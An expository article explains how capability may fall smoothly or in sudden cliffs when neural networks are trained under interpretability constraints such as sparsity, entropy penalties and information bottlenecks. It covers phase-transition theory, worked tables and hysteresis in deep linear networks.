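# Capability cliffs in models constrained to be interpretable

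## What does it mean to constrain a model to be interpretable, and what would count as a cliff?

An interpretability constraint is a restriction that developers impose on a neural network to make its computation easier for people to understand. Such restrictions usually reduce the network's capability, or how well it does its task. Researchers measure capability by prediction loss, which falls as the network's predictions improve, or by accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A capability cliff is a point where a slight tightening of the restriction causes a large drop in capability. Whether capability falls smoothly or in cliffs will largely determine if anyone builds large AI models under such restrictions.

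A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the prediction loss is low. Ordinary training does not favour weights whose computation a person could follow.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

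Most networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to thousands of others, far too many for a person to trace, as OpenAI noted in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Asking what each neuron responds to avoids tracing connections, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Its activation alone does not show which of the two is in the picture.

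One proposed cause is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. A network has more useful features to represent than it has neurons, but most features are rare, so several can share the same neurons with only occasional confusion between them.

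When features are rare, letting two of them share a number loses less information than reserving it for one. Suppose a layer has only one number, h, to pass on the strengths of two features, a and b. It can set h = a − b, and later layers can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This works when only one feature is present, but when both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand. Reserving h for the first feature would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then miss the second feature on one input in a hundred.

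If developers forbid features from sharing neurons, a network of the same size has to drop some features, so there is reason to expect it to be less capable. Elhage and colleagues expected the loss in capability to be large for a model with a fixed number of neurons. They were less sure about a model with a fixed amount of computation, since some architectures can add neurons without running all of them on every input.

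Superposition is still a contested hypothesis. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats it as the main obstacle to reading a network's weights directly. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its classic examples. Cammarata thinks that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and that the apparent clutter is mostly that function spreading into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

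Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a neuron by the inputs it responds to or by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the next word "John". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can also depend on what one accepts as a single concept, though they too find some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic. Even if neurons are clean, there may be too many to follow. Replying to Cammarata in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger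 number.

The dispute matters for predicting how much capability a constraint would remove. If most neurons already have one job, requiring every neuron to have one job would remove little. It also wouldn't reduce the number of active neurons and connections, which is a separate obstacle to interpretability.

### Sparsity, entropy and bottlenecks

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) distinguishes constraints written into the training objective from those built into the architecture. Most constraints in use belong to one of three families.

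Sparsity means forcing most of a network's weights or activations to zero. Weight sparsity removes connections, while activation sparsity leaves only a few neurons active on any one input. Two common measures are L0, which counts the nonzero entries, and L1, which adds up their magnitudes. The weights 3, 0, −0.5 and 0.1 have an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 3.6. Halving them leaves L0 at 3 but cuts L1 to 1.8. An L1 penalty therefore shrinks the remaining weights as well as removing others, whereas an L0 penalty depends only on how many weights are nonzero.

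L0, the number of nonzero weights, is closer to what someone interpreting the network wants, but it is awkward to train with. Training follows slopes, and a count has no slope to follow. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.09 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops by one only when the weight reaches zero. Checking every combination is impractical because n weights allow 2ⁿ patterns of zeros. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) avoids this problem by attaching a random gate to each weight, which sets the weight to exactly zero when closed. The penalty applies to the probability that each gate is open, which varies smoothly, so ordinary training can reduce it.

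Entropy penalties limit how widely a decision spreads its reliance. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, built classifiers that work from named concepts. For each class, their method adds up the magnitudes of the weights leading out of each concept and converts the totals into shares α₁, …, αₖ that sum to 1. The penalty is the entropy of those shares:

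H = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

H is about 1.39 when four concepts are equally important, about 0.17 when their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and zero when one concept has all the importance. Halving every weight would lower an L1 penalty but raise the entropy, because the shares would become more even.

A bottleneck makes information pass through a narrow or labelled channel. In one example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a network predicts ten clinical measures from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, then grades the arthritis from those ten numbers alone. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that number and see whether the grade changes. Other bottlenecks have no labels and only limit how much information about the input a representation can retain.

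### Penalties and budgets

A single template covers most of these methods. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize

L(θ) + λ · C(θ)

Here L is the prediction loss and C is some measure of complexity, such as L0, L1 or entropy. Developers choose the penalty strength λ, and a larger λ means a tighter constraint. If C counts nonzero weights and λ is 0.001, keeping a weight is worthwhile only if removing it would raise the prediction loss by more than 0.001. Concept bottlenecks fit this template a little loosely. In one of their training schemes, Koh and colleagues use the error on the ten clinical measures as C, so at λ = 0 the ten numbers can encode anything and the model is an ordinary one.

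The alternative is a budget, which fixes the complexity and leaves training to do the best it can within the limit:

minimize L(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ K

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which are based on the standard architecture for language models, are an example of models constrained to be interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, so the finished model has exactly as many nonzero weights as they chose.

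*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) favours budgets for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty strength λ sets the rate of a trade-off but not the resulting level, so a team that wants half its weights at zero cannot work out in advance which λ will achieve that. A budget K is set directly in the units of the quantity being limited. The two approaches can also produce different models, even at what looks like the same level of constraint.

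### Gradual decline, kink, jump and cliff

The figures in this table are invented. They show the prediction loss of four imaginary models as their developers tighten a constraint from level 1 to level 6 by raising λ or lowering K. Higher loss means less capability.

| Constraint level | Gradual decline | Kink | Jump | Steep fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
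| 3 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 4.25 | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.13 | 2.33 |
| 4.5 | 2.14 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.54 |
| 4.75 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 2.32 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In a gradual decline, each further level adds about as much loss as the one before, and the rate may drift but never changes abruptly. At a kink, the rate changes abruptly, here from 0.04 per level to 0.20, but the loss still rises continuously. At a jump, the loss skips over a range of values. In the fourth column, it rises by 0.80 at a single point somewhere between levels 4.5 and 4.75, and a gap of that size would remain however finely the developers divided that interval.

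The last column looks exactly like a jump to anyone who measures only at whole levels, but finer measurements show a continuous climb. The difference hardly matters for most practical purposes, so "cliff" covers both a jump and a fall so steep over a small range of the constraint that it acts as one. How small the range must be is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable test is whether the whole fall fits inside the smallest step a developer would normally take. Real measurements make the two even harder to tell apart, because two training runs with identical settings seldom end at exactly the same loss.

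There is some theoretical reason to suspect abrupt changes. Elhage and colleagues came to think of superposition and polysemanticity as "phases with sharp transitions". But they were describing how a network arranges its features, and that arrangement could switch suddenly without a jump in the loss.

Some researchers would add a flat column to the table. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reject the common view that interpretability reduces capability, and Barbiero attributes the trade-off to how people design models. If they are right, some constraints barely reduce capability. But Madsen and colleagues' main claim is about increasing training compute, and a constraint that has little effect on capability as models grow could still reduce it severely if tightened.

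### Why the shape matters to a lab

If capability falls gradually as the constraint tightens, a lab can tighten it one level at a time, compare the capability lost with what it can now understand, and stop when the next level no longer seems worth the loss. It may be able to make up the loss by training a somewhat larger model. Beyond a kink, capability falls faster, but the lab can see the new rate after one step, while it is still easy to go back.

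This way of working fails when there is a cliff. All four columns of the table agree up to level 4, so a team that ended its trials there would project a loss of 2.16 at level 5. For two of the four models, the actual loss would be 2.96. Differences in model size can also make trials misleading. Large training runs are expensive, so labs normally test a method on small models and use the same settings on large ones. If the small model's cliff is at level 6 and the large model's is at level 4.5, a trial on the small model at level 5 will look safe even though the large model would be past its cliff.

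Tuning λ is difficult even without cliffs. Ramirez and colleagues observe that the effect of a penalty coefficient is often nonlinear and hard to predict even within one task, that a good value rarely transfers to another task or architecture, and that each attempt takes a full training run. Near a cliff, a λ slightly too large can waste the whole run instead of making the model slightly worse.

The easy remedy after such a failure is to lower λ and train again. Ramirez and colleagues warn that this relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. A lab could therefore retreat from a cliff, and give up much of the interpretability it wanted, without recording the change. Raising K instead would at least change a number that everyone can read.

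## What does information-bottleneck theory predict as the bottleneck tightens?

When a bottleneck limits only the amount of information, researchers can calculate the best possible encoder for simple problems at every level of tightness. In the noisy problems they have solved exactly, capability declines without jumps, though the rate of decline changes suddenly at some points. Neural networks trained under the same kind of constraint often seem to lose capability more abruptly, partly because measuring accuracy makes a gradual change look sharper and partly because training sometimes fails.

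### Trading detail for prediction

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a friend always reports the toss correctly, the report and the toss share one bit of mutual information. They share zero bits if the friend guesses at random, and about 0.53 if the friend is right 90% of the time.

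Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, considered an input X, a target Y and a compressed representation Z computed from X alone. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the transcript, Z can leave out the speaker's accent and the noise of the room. If Y is the speaker's identity, the accent matters and most of the words do not. The best Z minimizes

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

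The first term is the information that Z retains about the input, and the second is the information it provides about the target. Because β multiplies the second term, **lowering β tightens the constraint**, whereas raising the penalty strength λ tightens it. Dividing the objective by β gives λ = 1/β as the penalty on each bit retained. With the best possible decoder, every bit of I(Z;Y) that the encoder discards adds exactly one bit of prediction loss.

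At β = 0 the best encoder gives every input the same code, and as β grows it distinguishes inputs more finely. Z gets all its information about Y through X, so it can never hold more bits about Y than about X. When β ≤ 1, the penalty for the bits about X is therefore at least as large as the reward for the bits about Y. As β falls, every bottleneck reaches the point where all inputs share one code by β = 1, and most reach it at a higher β.

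### The Gaussian case

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for data that follow bell curves and have only linear relationships. Such data split into separate components, each a weighted sum of the numbers in X. For each component, let e be the share of its variance that Y, the target, leaves unexplained. (The values of e are the eigenvalues of Σ(x|y)Σ(x)⁻¹, where Σ(x) is the covariance of X and Σ(x|y) is its covariance given Y.) Components with lower e predict Y better, so one with e = 0.2 is a good predictor and one with e = 0.9 is a poor one.

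The best encoder keeps a component only while β is above a critical value:

β = 1 / (1 − e)

A developer who starts at β = 20 and tightens the bottleneck will lose the e = 0.9 component first, at its critical value of β = 10. The critical values for the e = 0.5 component and the strongest component, e = 0.2, are 2 and 1.25. Above its critical value, each component supplies ½ log₂((β − 1)/(βe)) bits about the target, which gives the following figures.

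| β | Bits from e = 0.2 | Bits from e = 0.5 | Bits from e = 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.124 | 0.463 | 0.039 | 1.626 |
| 10 | 1.085 | 0.424 | 0 | 1.509 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0 | 1.339 |
| 2 | 0.661 | 0 | 0 | 0.661 |
| 1.5 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Capability does not jump anywhere in this table. The number of components changes abruptly, from three to two to one, but each component has already shrunk to zero by the time the encoder drops it. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, emphasize that the directions in the data that the encoder uses never depend on β. Only the gain on each direction does, and the gains reach zero at different values of β.

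Chechik and colleagues call these second-order transitions, a term from physics. The slope of the minimized total loss plotted against λ is I(X;Z), the information retained. In a first-order transition, this slope is discontinuous and capability can jump. In a second-order transition, the slope is continuous but its rate of change is not, so the information retained here shrinks without a break.

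As β falls, the loss of information about the target also slows at each kink. Just above β = 2, two components remain, and both lose information at the same rate. Just below it, only one remains, so the total rate of loss halves. A lab watching for accelerating losses as a warning of worse to come would instead see a reassuring slowdown at each transition.

The fall can still be steep if a component predicts the target almost perfectly. With e = 0.001, a component supplies about 5 bits at λ = 0, 3.3 bits at λ = 0.9, and none at λ = 0.999, so it loses two-thirds of its information in the last tenth of the range. In the limit where the input determines the label completely, a penalty on information behaves differently enough to need separate treatment.

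The critical values do not seem to depend much on how one measures information. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) replaces the usual measure with the Rényi and Jeffreys measures and finds that the encoders differ, but the transitions occur at the same values of β.

### Where the bottleneck shuts completely

Most real data are not Gaussian. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied the point at which the best encoder for general data retains nothing. In one experiment they trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels at random. They used the variational information bottleneck (VIB), a version for neural networks that replaces both information terms with approximations that are easier to compute. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than chance, and above it their accuracy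 rose sharply. With noisier labels the threshold could be as high as about 500.

This threshold depends on the easiest thing to learn in the data. Wu and colleagues show that it is low when there is a large group of typical examples that the input identifies with confidence and whose label is uncommon among the rest. They call this group the conspicuous subset. For two equally common classes with a share p of the labels flipped, their formula reduces to

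β = 1 / (1 − 2p)²

which is 2.78 when p = 0.2. The networks in the experiment needed 3.25, so they began to learn somewhat later than an ideal encoder would.

Limited capacity may be part of the reason. When Wu and colleagues compared networks with 128 and 512 neurons per hidden layer, the smaller ones needed a larger β before they learned anything. A network too small to separate two classes is much like one trained on noisy labels. A small model can therefore fail to learn anything under a constraint that would still let a larger model learn. A lab that tested a bottleneck on small models would then be too pessimistic about this threshold in large ones.

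The prediction was much closer on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 20% label noise, the calculated threshold was 1.0483, and the lowest β at which a network beat chance was 1.048.

### Finding the other transitions

A year later, Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extended this analysis to all the transitions between an empty representation and a detailed one. They take the best encoder at some β and check whether a tiny change could improve it.

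Suppose the change would add a small amount a to the information retained about the input and a small amount b to the information about the target. Since the encoder is already the best one at this β, the first-order effects of the change cancel, and a and b are what is left at second order. The change lowers the objective only if a − βb is negative, which means that β must exceed a/b. Let G be the smallest value of a/b over all possible changes. While β is below G, no small change helps and the encoder sits at a minimum, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. When β rises past G, the bowl tips downwards in one direction and the minimum becomes a saddle. Wu and Fischer define a transition as this loss of stability, and they prove that it happens where

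G = β

As β falls, the same events happen in reverse. When a distinction no longer justifies the bits needed to encode it, the encoder merges the inputs it used to keep apart.

They also show what G measures. Take a group of inputs that the encoder currently gives the same code. Among them, look for some function of the input and some function of the target that are as strongly correlated as possible, and let ρ be the strongest such correlation for any code. Then, under mild conditions,

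G = 1/ρ²

The next transition comes at β = 4 if the strongest correlation that the encoder has not yet captured is 0.5, and at β = 16 if it is 0.25. The Gaussian formula is a special case, since 1 − e is the squared correlation between a component and the target. The general version also covers nonlinear relationships, and it too predicts that the bottleneck removes the weakest relationships first and the strongest last. For classification with n classes, Wu and Fischer conjecture that there are at most n − 1 transitions, because each transition separates at least one class from the others.

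Wu and Fischer's algorithm searches for transitions using only one trained network, which avoids the heavy computation of training a new network at every β. The first stage trains an ordinary classifier, with no bottleneck, and records the probability it assigns to each class for each example. The second stage uses only those probabilities. It computes the best encoder at the current β, calculates G for that encoder, sets β to G and repeats. When β and G match, the algorithm records a transition, raises β slightly and continues. Setting β directly to G lets the search skip long ranges of β where nothing changes.

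However, the test considers only small changes to the current encoder, and a very different encoder could become better while the current one is still stable. The best encoder would then change abruptly, and the test would not detect this. G. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Intelligence, physics and information* (Wu, 2020), accordingly describes the technique as a way to predict second-order transitions. The 2019 paper's test is also local, so it gives only an upper limit on the β at which learning becomes worthwhile. The method can therefore find likely changes in the slope of capability but could miss sudden jumps.

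### How well the predictions held up

In the cleanest test, which used no neural network, Wu and Fischer made up a dataset in which the input, the target and the code could each take only three values, and computed the best encoder at each β. The code's information about the target had kinks at β = 2.07 and β = 5.62, and G equalled β at exactly those points. As the bottleneck tightened, the encoder stopped distinguishing two of the three inputs from each other at 5.62, and stopped distinguishing any of them at 2.07. Other random datasets of this kind gave similarly close matches.

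The next test used handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with a different amount of label noise for each digit. The algorithm predicted three transitions. Wu and Fischer then trained a separate network at each β, using a method closely related to VIB, and recorded the accuracy for each digit. As β rose, the networks learned 2 first, then 3, 0 and 1, in order from the most to the least reliable labels. The first two predicted transitions closely matched the points where the networks began to learn 3 and 0, but the networks learned 1 at a lower β than predicted. Wu and Fischer suggest that this mismatch arose because the networks minimize an approximation of the true objective.

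Wu and Fischer trained 251 networks on CIFAR10 with 20% label noise, at values of β from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.02. The noise was concentrated on similar classes, so 28% of cats were labeled "dog". The algorithm predicted nine transitions, one fewer than the number of classes. It located the onset of learning and most of the obvious early transitions well. It predicted none between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, where the measured information rose smoothly. It seemed to miss some later transitions, and they again suspect the approximation is the cause.

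The accuracy curve had what they call discrete jumps. Just below β = 2, accuracy on the training images fell as β rose, so a slightly tighter bottleneck made the networks more accurate. The theory doesn't rule this out, because the objective rewards information about the target, which is a different quantity from accuracy.

### Accuracy can seem to jump where information bends

The difference between information and accuracy may explain some of the jumps. Tavakoli and Bose solve an example exactly. The input is a pair of random signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product, flipped 10% of the time. The best encoder transmits the product with some errors of its own, which become more frequent as β falls. It stops transmitting any information at β = 1/0.8² = 1.5625, which matches the formula for flipped labels.

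Their equation for the best error rate shows what happens just above that point. At β = 1.5625, the code is useless, and a guess at the label is right half the time. At β = 1.5825, only 0.02 higher, accuracy is nearly 63%. Since the flipped labels limit accuracy to 90%, this is almost a third of the possible improvement. But the code carries only 0.046 bits about the label, or about 9% of the 0.53 bits available. Near the threshold, information grows in proportion to the distance from it, while accuracy grows with the square root of that distance, so accuracy rises much faster at first.

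The step between β = 1.5625 and β = 1.5825 is the same size as the steps in the CIFAR10 experiment. If Wu and Fischer had plotted accuracy for this problem at that spacing, they would have seen a rise of about 13 points from one network to the next, even though the ideal encoder changes continuously. In general, if there are finitely many codes and the encoder changes continuously, the accuracy of the best guess also changes continuously.

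The CIFAR10 jumps may still have been discontinuities rather than steep climbs, because the theorem concerns ideal encoders. The networks minimized an approximate objective, started from different random weights, and could settle on solutions that were not the best. They also all began training at β = 100 and moved down to their assigned value, so the experiment could not show whether networks that started tight and were then loosened would have reached the same solutions. For a lab, a 13-point change in accuracy in a single normal step would be a cliff either way, but tracking prediction loss as well would show that the underlying change was smaller.

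Some abrupt changes are failures of training. Tavakoli and Bose compared two ways to build a bottlenecked classifier on four image datasets. In the usual variational information bottleneck (VIB), they train the whole network from scratch for each strength λ of the information penalty. In their alternative, they train a network with no penalty, freeze it, and then train only a small compressor and decoder for each λ. Averaged over eight penalty strengths, the frozen version reached 65.6% accuracy and the usual VIB reached 57.3%. Most of the difference came at strong compression, where the usual VIBs collapsed.

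Freezing part of the network cannot improve the best achievable total loss, because a network trained as a whole could learn the same encoder. So the extra collapse probably came from the training process or the approximate objective, and a lab that encountered it might recover some capability without loosening the constraint. The comparison is imperfect, since the same λ does not guarantee that both versions retain the same amount of information.

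### Following one solution as β changes

*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) follows a known solution as the bottleneck tightens, instead of training separate models. Its algorithm lowers β in small steps, uses the slope of the current solution to estimate the next one, and merges codes that have become redundant, until only one code is left. The paper concentrates on continuous transitions because, in its author's experience, they are far more common than discontinuous ones. This is some evidence that the bottleneck normally produces kinks, though it can also produce true jumps.

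Precise measurements matter most near a transition, where they are also hardest to get. Agmon, Benger and colleagues argue that the number of iterations the standard iterative algorithms need grows without limit as they approach a transition. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore return an encoder that has not converged, which could blur or shift the measured transition.

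*Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (Alpay, 2025) also follows solutions in small steps and checks the curvature for signs of a coming transition. But the method gets much of its smoothness by changing the objective, replacing I(X;Z) with a function such as its square and rewarding randomness in the encoder. The tests cover only two tiny artificial datasets. Alpay presents one of them, a binary signal with random flips, as a typical case of abrupt change, but this is hard to reconcile with Tavakoli and Bose's exact solution for the same kind of signal.

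*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) applies the information bottleneck to gene regulation, and sets the compression with a budget, the number of components in Z, instead of with β. As the number increases, the information rises in sharp transitions separated by plateaus. For one simple type of gene regulation, it levels off at two components, matching the two proteins that regulate the gene. In that case, someone removing components one at a time would lose no information until they went from two to one. Steps are less surprising here than with β, because components come in whole numbers and the change in between can't be observed.

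### From ten classes to a language model

The neural-network experiments all involved image classification with ten classes or fewer, and those that mapped the transitions used deliberately noisy labels. None used a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). If the conjecture about the number of classes also holds for language models, it allows tens of thousands of transitions.

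A large number of transitions might well look like a smooth decline. In the Gaussian case, every surviving component loses information at the same rate, so when one of three components disappears, the total rate of loss drops by a third. When one of a thousand disappears, it drops by 0.1%, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. On this reasoning, a bottlenecked language model should decline fairly smoothly overall while individual abilities disappear one after another, the least predictable first. An average loss over all text could hide the disappearance of a rare but important ability.

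It is less clear how much of this applies to other interpretability constraints. Wu and Fischer expected their approach to extend to other objectives that balance prediction against complexity, but they tested it only on the information bottleneck. The gradual fading occurs because a component that carries almost no information about X adds almost nothing to I(X;Z). An L0 penalty, by contrast, is the same for every nonzero weight, however small.

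## Why would a feature fade out in one network and vanish at once in another?

Whether a network loses a feature gradually or suddenly depends on how many layers of weights must combine to produce it, and on how fast the penalty grows with the size of those weights. The clearest results are for the squared-weight penalty, where C(θ) is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Developers usually add this penalty, also called L2 regularization or weight decay, to stop a network from fitting noise in its training data, not to make it interpretable. But theorists have worked out the best network at each penalty strength λ for any number of layers, at least in simple cases.

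### A product of weights against a sum of squares

In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by weights and adds up the results. A linear network of any depth can compute only what a single layer could, but depth still matters because the penalty applies to each layer's weights separately. They proved that a network with no hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) has no transition as λ rises. With one hidden layer, the transition is second-order, and beyond it the best network has all its weights at zero and gives the same output for every input. With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order.

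The difference comes from depth, because the learning signal is multiplied by a weight at each layer. If every weight has the same small value b, a signal that passes through n layers of weights is multiplied by bⁿ, so the benefit of learning grows like bⁿ. The penalty grows like b² at any depth. At b = 0.1, the benefit is proportional to 0.1 with one layer of weights, 0.01 with two and 0.001 with three, while the penalty is proportional to 0.01 in every case.

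With one layer of weights, the benefit of a small enough weight always exceeds its penalty, so a larger λ makes the best weight smaller but never zero. With two layers, the benefit and the penalty shrink at the same rate as the weights approach zero, so the best weights fall gradually to zero as λ approaches the strength of the signal. With three or more, the penalty always exceeds the benefit near zero, so only fairly large weights can have a net benefit. Once λ is large enough that even those don't, the best solution jumps from large weights to zero.

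In Ziyin and Ueda's simulations, the network with one hidden layer reached its transition at λ ≈ 0.45, close to the predicted value, which is the strength of the correlation between input and target. The network with two hidden layers did so at about 0.15, where the size of the penalty term fell abruptly to zero. The abstract of *Geometry of Learning* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2025) swaps the two transition orders, but the body of the paper agrees with Ziyin and Ueda.

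Ziyin and Ueda also proved that the minimized total loss can't jump at any finite depth, even in nonlinear networks. For a fixed set of weights, a tiny increase in λ adds only a tiny amount to the total loss, so the minimum can't jump either. At a first-order transition, the prediction loss therefore rises by exactly as much as the penalty falls. A lab that plotted only the total training loss would see a kink where capability jumped.

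They found the same pattern in networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, where the transition was second-order with one hidden layer and first-order with two. They warn that the theory may not cover ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, because it has a corner exactly where all the weights are zero. The counting argument probably still holds, since doubling the weights in all n layers of a ReLU network without bias terms still multiplies its output by 2ⁿ.

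### Losing three features one at a time

Ziyin and Ueda's theorems concern the point where the network loses all its features. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, worked out what happens before that point in linear networks with many inputs and outputs. A feature here is a direction in the input that predicts a direction in the target. Its strength η is the covariance between the two, and κ is the variance of the input along that direction. As λ rises, the best network drops its features one by one, starting with the weakest.

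The penalty is lowest when all the layers share a feature's strength equally. If two layers must multiply a signal by 0.64, weights of 0.8 and 0.8 have a sum of squares of 1.28, whereas 1.6 and 0.4 have 2.72. So a single number σ, the same in all n layers, describes each feature, and its strength in the output is σⁿ. When the features of the input line up with those of the target, each one contributes its own separate term to the loss:

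κσ²ⁿ − 2ησⁿ + nλσ²

The first two terms are the squared prediction error, less a constant, and the third is the penalty. With κ = 1, the error for that feature is (η − σⁿ)², which reaches its maximum of η² when the network drops the feature. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that any solution other than σ = 0 must satisfy

λ = σⁿ⁻²(η − σⁿ)

For n = 2 (one hidden layer), this gives σ² = η − λ, so the feature's output strength falls steadily as λ rises and reaches zero at λ = η. Its error is λ² up to that point, where capability has a kink but no jump.

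For n = 3, the best network drops the feature when keeping it is no better than σ = 0, where the feature's loss is zero. Setting the loss to zero, substituting for λ and simplifying leaves

σⁿ = η(n − 2)/(n − 1)

for any n above 2. With n = 3, the feature is still at half its full strength when the best network drops it, at λ = (η/2)^(4/3). Its error is then a quarter of the maximum, and it leaps to all of it. Ladewig and colleagues' general formula for this threshold gives the same value at n = 3. Their own example has features of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30, for which the numbers are as follows.

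| Feature strength η | n = 2: fades to zero at λ | n = 3: best network drops it at λ | n = 3: error just before | n = 3: error just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.090 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.076 | 0.303 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.226 | 0.903 |

The jumps grow as the constraint tightens, from 0.07 to 0.23 to 0.68, because the strongest features vanish last. In a network like this, a small early jump would be a sign of larger ones to come. The formula also gives a threshold of 0.137 for a feature of strength 0.45, which is close to the 0.15 that Ziyin and Ueda measured, although the two set-ups differ.

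With more layers, the drop is sharper and happens at a smaller penalty. In a network with n layers of weights, the error just before the drop is 1/(n − 1)² of the maximum, which is a ninth for four layers and about 1% for ten. The best ten-layer network drops the η = 0.95 feature at λ ≈ 0.09, while the feature still works almost perfectly. Ziyin and Ueda showed that in the limit of infinite depth, any penalty, however small, makes the best network useless.

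### Tightening and loosening lead to different networks

These thresholds describe the best network at each λ, which training may not find. With n = 3, the solution that keeps the η = 0.95 feature stops being the best one at λ = 0.371, but it remains a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse. Training moves in small steps that lower the loss, so a network that already has the feature can keep it. The local minimum disappears only at λ = 3(η/4)^(4/3), or about 0.441.

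The next table gives the error for this feature as a share of its maximum. The last column is for a network whose constraint a developer tightens in small steps, starting each step from the previous weights.

| λ | n = 2 | n = 3, best network | n = 3, tightened slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.37 | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.38 | 16% | 100% | 27% |
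| 0.44 | 21% | 100% | 52% |
| 0.45 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer then loosens the constraint, a network with three or more layers of weights never regains the lost feature without some randomness in training, however far the constraint is loosened, because σ = 0 is a local minimum at every λ above zero. This is hysteresis, meaning that the result at a given λ depends on whether the developer reached it by tightening or loosening the constraint. Networks with two layers of weights (n = 2) don't have hysteresis, because they have only one minimum at each λ.

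Real training is random, mostly because each step uses a small random batch of data. To recover the feature, the network has to climb a barrier in the loss. This barrier shrinks quickly as λ falls. For η = 0.95, it drops from about 0.031 at λ = 0.3 to 0.001 at λ = 0.1. Lowering λ a lot therefore helps, though it doesn't remove the trap.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how long the escape takes in linear networks with three weight matrices and two features, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. Starting from random weights, a network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). A network that had already lost the weaker feature under a tighter penalty regained it abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. One that had lost both took more than 10,000. The paper gives λ as 0.32 in the text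 and 0.03 in a caption. By Ladewig and colleagues' formula, the best network drops the weaker feature at about 0.29, so 0.03 fits better with the claim that the trapped networks were escaping to a better solution.

The logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A trap therefore takes much longer to escape with large batches and small steps. After a cliff of this kind, a lab could need far less compute to return to an earlier checkpoint or start again than to loosen λ and keep training.

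Retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee the better solution, though. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers from random weights of two typical sizes, 0.3 and 0.01. Networks that started with the smaller weights tended to end at zero, while those that started with the larger weights tended to learn. Over a wide range of λ, one of the two starting sizes left the network stuck in the worse solution. Two teams that test the same architecture on the same data could therefore report cliffs in different places.

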